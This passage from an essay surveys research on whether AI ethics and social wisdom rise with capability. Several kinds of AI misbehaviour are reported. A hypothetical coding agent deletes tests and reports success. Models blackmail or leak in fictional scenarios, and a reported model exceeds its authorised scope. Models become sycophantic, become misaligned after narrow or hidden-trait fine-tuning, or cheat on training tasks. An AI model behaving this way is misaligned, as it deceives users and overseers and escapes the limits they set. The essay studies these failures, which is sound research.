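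Chang replies that getting better at pursuing a goal does not give a system the authority to question that goal. He imagines a coding agent told to clean up a software project. It deletes the tests, rewrites the documentation and reports success. The project looks tidier, but its programmers used those tests to find mistakes. He adds that if intelligence implied wisdom, the orthogonality thesis would be false, and that faults such as sycophancy have persisted through several generations of more capable models.

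He proposes a layer that examines a goal before the rest of the system pursues it. The layer must state how far ahead the system will count consequences, whose interests it will count, and which losses it will treat as irreversible. It may not quietly ignore any of these. If the daughter asks an assistant to get her mother's house sold, the layer's four parts might work as follows:

- The Structural Utility Transform rewrites the goal. "Get the house sold" might become "find an arrangement that suits all three people for several years and that they can reverse if it fails".
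- The Moral Admissibility Interface checks the plan for faults such as deception or the exclusion of someone affected, and would object to hiding the sale from the mother.
- The Arbitration and Escalation Controller deals with conflicts and missing evidence. It can revise the goal, choose a reversible step such as a trial stay, refer the matter to a person, or refuse.
- The Value Revision Channel lets people with proper authority change the rules but protects some rules from predictable pressure. Chang compares this to Odysseus, who had himself bound before he could hear the Sirens.

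The design is useful as a list of what a system should check, but Chang has not yet provided formulas for it or tested it. The layer would also need considerable intelligence. It has to infer from the daughter's message that the mother lives in the house to count the mother's interests, and it needs some knowledge of property and old age to assess whether a sale is reversible. The same language model might do this work under a different instruction, in which case the layer would be a separate part of the program but not a separate ability.

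The orthogonality argument refutes the claim that intelligence guarantees wisdom, but not the weaker claim that the two usually grow together in systems trained on human text. Chang partly accepts the weaker claim. He agrees that more intelligent systems handle distant consequences and affected parties better on average, and that a model trained on human deliberation may pick up habits that look wise, although he expects adversarial pressure to expose the difference between those habits and wisdom. The persistence of sycophancy does not settle whether the weaker claim is true, because sycophancy can persist while becoming rarer or getting worse.

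### Social skill as part of general intelligence

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind define general intelligence broadly enough to include much of what advocates of artificial wisdom want. They divide it into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

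To measure how close a system is to AGI, Burnell and colleagues would give it tests of each faculty that it has not seen before. They would give the same tests, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The resulting profile would show what share of these people the system outperforms on each faculty. A system that beat nearly everyone at mathematics but fell below the median in social cognition would have a significant weakness, and Burnell and colleagues would expect it to struggle with some ordinary tasks.

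Social cognition in this framework includes working out what other people believe, feel and intend, as well as cooperating, negotiating and following social norms. Metacognition includes knowing one's limits, judging how likely one is to be right and correcting one's errors. A system that matched people on both could presumably notice that nobody had asked the mother what she wanted. On this definition, a developer who neglected these abilities would not have built AGI.

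But Burnell and colleagues also count deception and persuasion as social skills, though they note that these could be harmful. The manipulative daughter would do well on both. They put alignment with human values outside the ten faculties, among a system's "propensities", meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do. So Burnell and colleagues disagree with Chang about whether social judgement is partly a matter of intelligence, but their framework is compatible with Bostrom's thesis about goals.

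A definition also cannot show that progress in one faculty brings progress in another. Developers could make a model much better at reasoning while its social cognition hardly changed. They would have trouble telling, because social cognition and metacognition are among the areas where existing tests have large gaps, according to Burnell and colleagues.

### Comparing models of different ability

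One can test whether ethics comes with intelligence by checking whether more capable models behave better. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, did this for many benchmarks at once. Their title is their word for presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety. Their method has four steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and common sense.
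2. They rescaled each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.
3. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. A model's total on this combination is its capability score. The combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between the chat models.
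4. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, turning scores around where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and calculated how well the two rankings matched.

The last step uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. With n models and no ties, it equals 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Suppose five imaginary models have these ranks, with 1 as the best:

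| Model | Capability | Recognising wrongs | Resisting sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 2 |

For recognising wrongs, S is 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. For resisting sycophancy, S is 36 and the correlation is −0.8. The real results were similar:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
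|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| MACHIAVELLI | The model does less harm in text-based adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | The model does not just repeat the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |

The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so ETHICS resembled another capability test. More capable models scored higher on moral knowledge but behaved worse on the other two tests. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge tend to rise with capability, while scores on tests of moral conduct may not, but they warn against assuming this about any test without measuring it.

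These results count against the argument that smarter AI systems will be more moral because intelligent people tend to be more cooperative, which the researchers list and call dubious. They do not show that capability causes bad conduct. The more capable chat models might, for example, have had more training on users' ratings, which can reward flattery. That cannot be the whole explanation, because base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants, showed almost the same correlation for sycophancy, at −0.66. The exact figures are now of historical interest because all the models are old, with Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B among the highest in capability scores.

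### Does calibration come with capability?

Calibration matters to social wisdom because an adviser has to know when to ask questions before accusing someone. Ren and colleagues found that the correlation between chat models' calibration and their accuracy on a test of general knowledge depended on how they measured calibration. It was 0.96 by the Brier score but only 0.20 by root mean square calibration error.

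The Brier score, which also served as a training reward in the experiments on confidence, depends on accuracy as well as calibration. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer, and another is right 90% of the time and always assigns 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, with a calibration error of 0. When each answer is either right or wrong, the average Brier score of such a model is p(1 − p), where p is its accuracy. The first model therefore scores 0.24 and the second 0.09, and lower is better. The second model looks better calibrated on this measure only because it is more accurate.

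A developer could thus use Brier scores to claim that self-knowledge improves automatically with intelligence, although the other measure suggests that most of the improvement is in knowledge. Ren and colleagues also found that calibration error was on average 11.5% higher in chat models than in base models, so the training that turns a model into an assistant may make it worse at judging its own reliability.

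### Newer models

Later studies also find that capability and good conduct often do not rise together, but they make the negative relation look less certain. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used two tests of academic knowledge to measure capability in 21 models released in 2024 and 2025. Capability correlated at 0.60 with success in simulated customer service, but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios where a model could do either. Mistral Large blackmailed someone or leaked information in 85% of decisions, compared with 1% for o3-mini.

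When the researchers added 19 models, the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks shrank to −0.16. The correlation between capability and resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, rose from 0.08 to 0.34. Both changes were too uncertain to show that newer models differ from older ones. Such correlations can mislead when the sample is small. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety tests across seven models, but it vanished when they expanded the sample to 18.

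Models from different companies behaved differently even when their knowledge scores were similar. Among models from the same company, capability had no consistent relation to either kind of safety. This suggests that a company's training choices affect conduct more than general knowledge does, but Wang and colleagues call all their analyses exploratory and ran each model only once. Knowledge tests may also miss the planning ability that an agent needs.

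*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests whether models can apply abstract human rights to people's actual lives, and its results allow comparisons between models from the same company. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 higher on avoiding harm. Comparing models from one developer removes some differences in approach, but the models may still have been trained differently.

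Weak models can also seem safe because they fail at harmful tasks. One test in Wang and colleagues' study gives agents such tasks and scores how much of each task they complete. An agent that tries to commit a fraud and fails counts as safe, just like one that refuses. As agents become more competent, some of these failures will become successes, and safety scores will fall even if the agents are no more willing to do harm.

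A case from September 2026 involves a similar difficulty. According to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope its operators had authorised. An assistant with this fault might send the daughter's letter to her brother when she had only asked for a draft. The case shows that a leading developer could not count on a very capable model to respect its limits. But the report is a second-hand account of one model, and staying within an authorised scope is a small part of ethics. A more capable agent can also find more ways to exceed its scope, so it might do so more often without being more inclined to. Testing whether capability was responsible would require giving weaker models the same tasks.

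### When narrow training changes conduct broadly

Models differ in so many ways that comparing them leaves too many possible explanations for the results. Researchers can avoid this problem by retraining a single model. In one experiment, a little extra training on insecure code made GPT-4o give malicious answers to about a fifth of a set of unrelated questions. Researchers call this kind of spread from narrow training to unrelated topics "emergent misalignment".

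In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found that broad misalignment after narrow training was nearly absent in weaker models and rose to about 50% of answers in GPT-4.1, a newer model than GPT-4o. More capable models may be better at working out what kind of conduct a set of examples implies, which would make them learn faster from bad examples as well as good ones. The comparison covers few models, but it does not support the idea that intelligence protects a model's values.

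The examples do not have to contain anything harmful. The researchers instructed one model to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers. It often added numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911. They then removed the instruction and trained another model on the sequences. That model also gave malicious answers, most often when the questions had the same format as the training examples. Models trained on sequences from a model without the evil instruction showed almost no change.

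Betley and colleagues also found that obeying harmful requests and volunteering malicious advice can occur separately. The models trained to write insecure code usually still refused plainly harmful requests, but they gave malicious advice to people who had asked for nothing of the kind. Other models, trained to obey harmful requests, did what harmful users wanted without becoming malicious towards everyone else.

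Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think the harmful training has a more ordinary effect than giving a model an evil character. They recorded a model's internal activity before the training and used it to measure how close each of 822 test prompts was to the training examples. After training, the model gave more malicious answers to the closer prompts, with an average correlation between distance and maliciousness of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that the researchers simply instructed to be evil did not show this pattern.

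Li and colleagues also looked for the change inside the models. Earlier researchers had reported that training on different harmful datasets shifts a model's internal activity in much the same direction. Li and colleagues found this for bad medical advice and risky financial advice, whose directions had a similarity of 0.77 in one model (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). For bad medical advice and insecure code, the similarity was −0.04. When they removed the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice, its misalignment increased.

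Presenting the same content in a different format, such as medical advice written as computer code, roughly halved the effect on average. A model might therefore behave well in conversation but badly when it fills in a form, even though the moral question is the same. Li and colleagues used another model to score maliciousness, and its scores correlated only moderately with human scores, at about 0.6.

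These experiments imply that a model's conduct can become much worse while it keeps enough general ability to write coherent answers. In that sense, ethics is separable from intelligence. Different kinds of ethical conduct are harder to separate from one another, because training that changes one can change others that the developer never considered. For instance, a company that trains an assistant to close property sales quickly should also check whether the training has made it less honest about medicine.

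Measuring this properly requires more than one score. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built EMERGE, a benchmark that tracks eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, hostility to humans and sycophancy. They applied it to eight models and 13 training datasets, leaving out questions from the same field as the training. For nearly every dataset, they also trained a second copy of the model on the same prompts with harmless answers. These copies stayed close to normal, which suggests that the harmful answers caused the change in behaviour.

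Domingues and colleagues found that two models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could have very different profiles across the eight behaviours. They also measured general capability, because a model that has merely become worse at answering can look malicious. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so some differences between profiles could be due to chance.

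### Can a system have one without the other?

Social wisdom and ethics might each be separable from general intelligence but not from each other. Cleverness can serve any goal, but Aristotle held that a person cannot be practically wise without being good, or fully good without practical wisdom. He compared someone with naturally good impulses but no understanding to a strong man who cannot see, and who falls harder when he stumbles.

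An assistant could be like the strong man. Suppose it never lies, respects the mother's right to decide, and refuses to help anyone deceive her. When the daughter asks about selling, it tells her to ask her mother at once, though her mother came home from hospital only yesterday and is frightened that her children want to be rid of her. The assistant has broken no moral rule and meant no harm, but it has handled the family badly. A socially wiser assistant would have asked how the mother was before suggesting when and how to raise the matter.

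The opposite combination is harder to describe, because social wisdom takes more than skill at reading people. But an assistant could understand very well what each person needs, take everyone's interests seriously, and still help the daughter lie to her brother about the roof because it expected all three to be happier after a sale. Its fault would be treating honesty as something it can give up for a better outcome.

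Whether this assistant counts as socially wise depends on the definition. Aristotle would not call it socially wise, because it lacks a virtue. For engineers, it is more practical to ask whether training a model to understand and weigh people's interests also makes it more honest, and whether training it to be honest helps it understand people.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) offers a precedent for changing one trait and measuring another. In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7%, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. They then used two methods to adjust the model's internal activity towards honesty, using a pattern extracted from the well-behaved version. Taking the better method on each measure, honesty rose to 79.4%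 and misaligned answers fell to 20.8%.

Honesty ended up higher than before the harmful training, but half of the misalignment remained. Honesty and alignment are evidently connected but distinct. Both belong to ethics, so we can't infer from this result whether ethics and social wisdom are connected.

### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could test this by making three copies of one model. They would train the first in social judgment, using cases with hidden facts and rewarding it for finding out what each person wants. They would train the second in ethics, such as keeping promises, telling the truth and respecting people's decisions, using cases that state all the relevant facts. The third would get the same prompts and amount of training, but with competent answers that teach neither trait. Repeating each training run several times would show how much the results vary by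 chance.

The researchers would have to hold general capability fixed, because otherwise any improvement might come from a general gain in ability. They could save many versions of each copy during training and compare only those with nearly equal scores on reasoning, planning, tool use and knowledge. They would then measure both traits in all three copies on subjects the training had not covered.

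The test questions must separate the traits, so an honest but tactless model and a tactful but dishonest one should answer each question differently. To test ethics, the daughter could ask for help with the lie about the roof, and the question could state that nobody will ever find out and everyone will be content. To test social judgement, the mother could tell her children to do whatever they think best. Neither child is lying to her or overriding her, but the assistant has to notice that she may not mean it and suggest a tactful way to find out.

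Suppose the results are as follows, with invented scores out of 100:

| Copy | General capability | Social judgement | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison training | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Trained in social judgement | 70 | 70 | 63 |
| Trained in ethics | 70 | 58 | 75 |

Direct training raised ethics by 15 points, and training in social judgement raised it by 3, or 20% as much. Direct training raised social judgement by 20 points, and training in ethics raised it by 8, or 40% as much. The comparison uses percentages because a point on one scale may not mean the same as a point on the other. With these figures, a developer would need to train both traits but might sensibly begin with ethics. If both percentages were near zero, the two research goals would be separate in practice, at least for that model. If both were near 100%, Aristotle's view would look right for machines too, and separate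 programmes would waste effort.

A fourth copy could test the question about general intelligence directly. Researchers would train it only on mathematics and programming until its capability rose well above 70, then measure the same two traits. Betley and colleagues cite work in which models that learned to cheat on their training tasks became misaligned more broadly, so the researchers would have to make sure that the fourth copy earned its rewards without cheating.

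The people who write the cases could also bias the result. If they are kind as well as perceptive, their examples of good social judgement will contain a good deal of ethics, and the copy trained on them will learn some of it whether or not the traits are naturally connected. A fifth copy would help detect this. Its cases would teach it to read people accurately without any concern for them, for example by predicting which argument the brother will find hardest to resist. If its ethics score stayed at 60 while that of the copy trained in social judgement rose, the rise probably came from learning to give weight to people's interests. If the fifth copy's score fell, training in social intelligence alone would make a model less ethical, and developers who train models to be persuasive would need to check for this.
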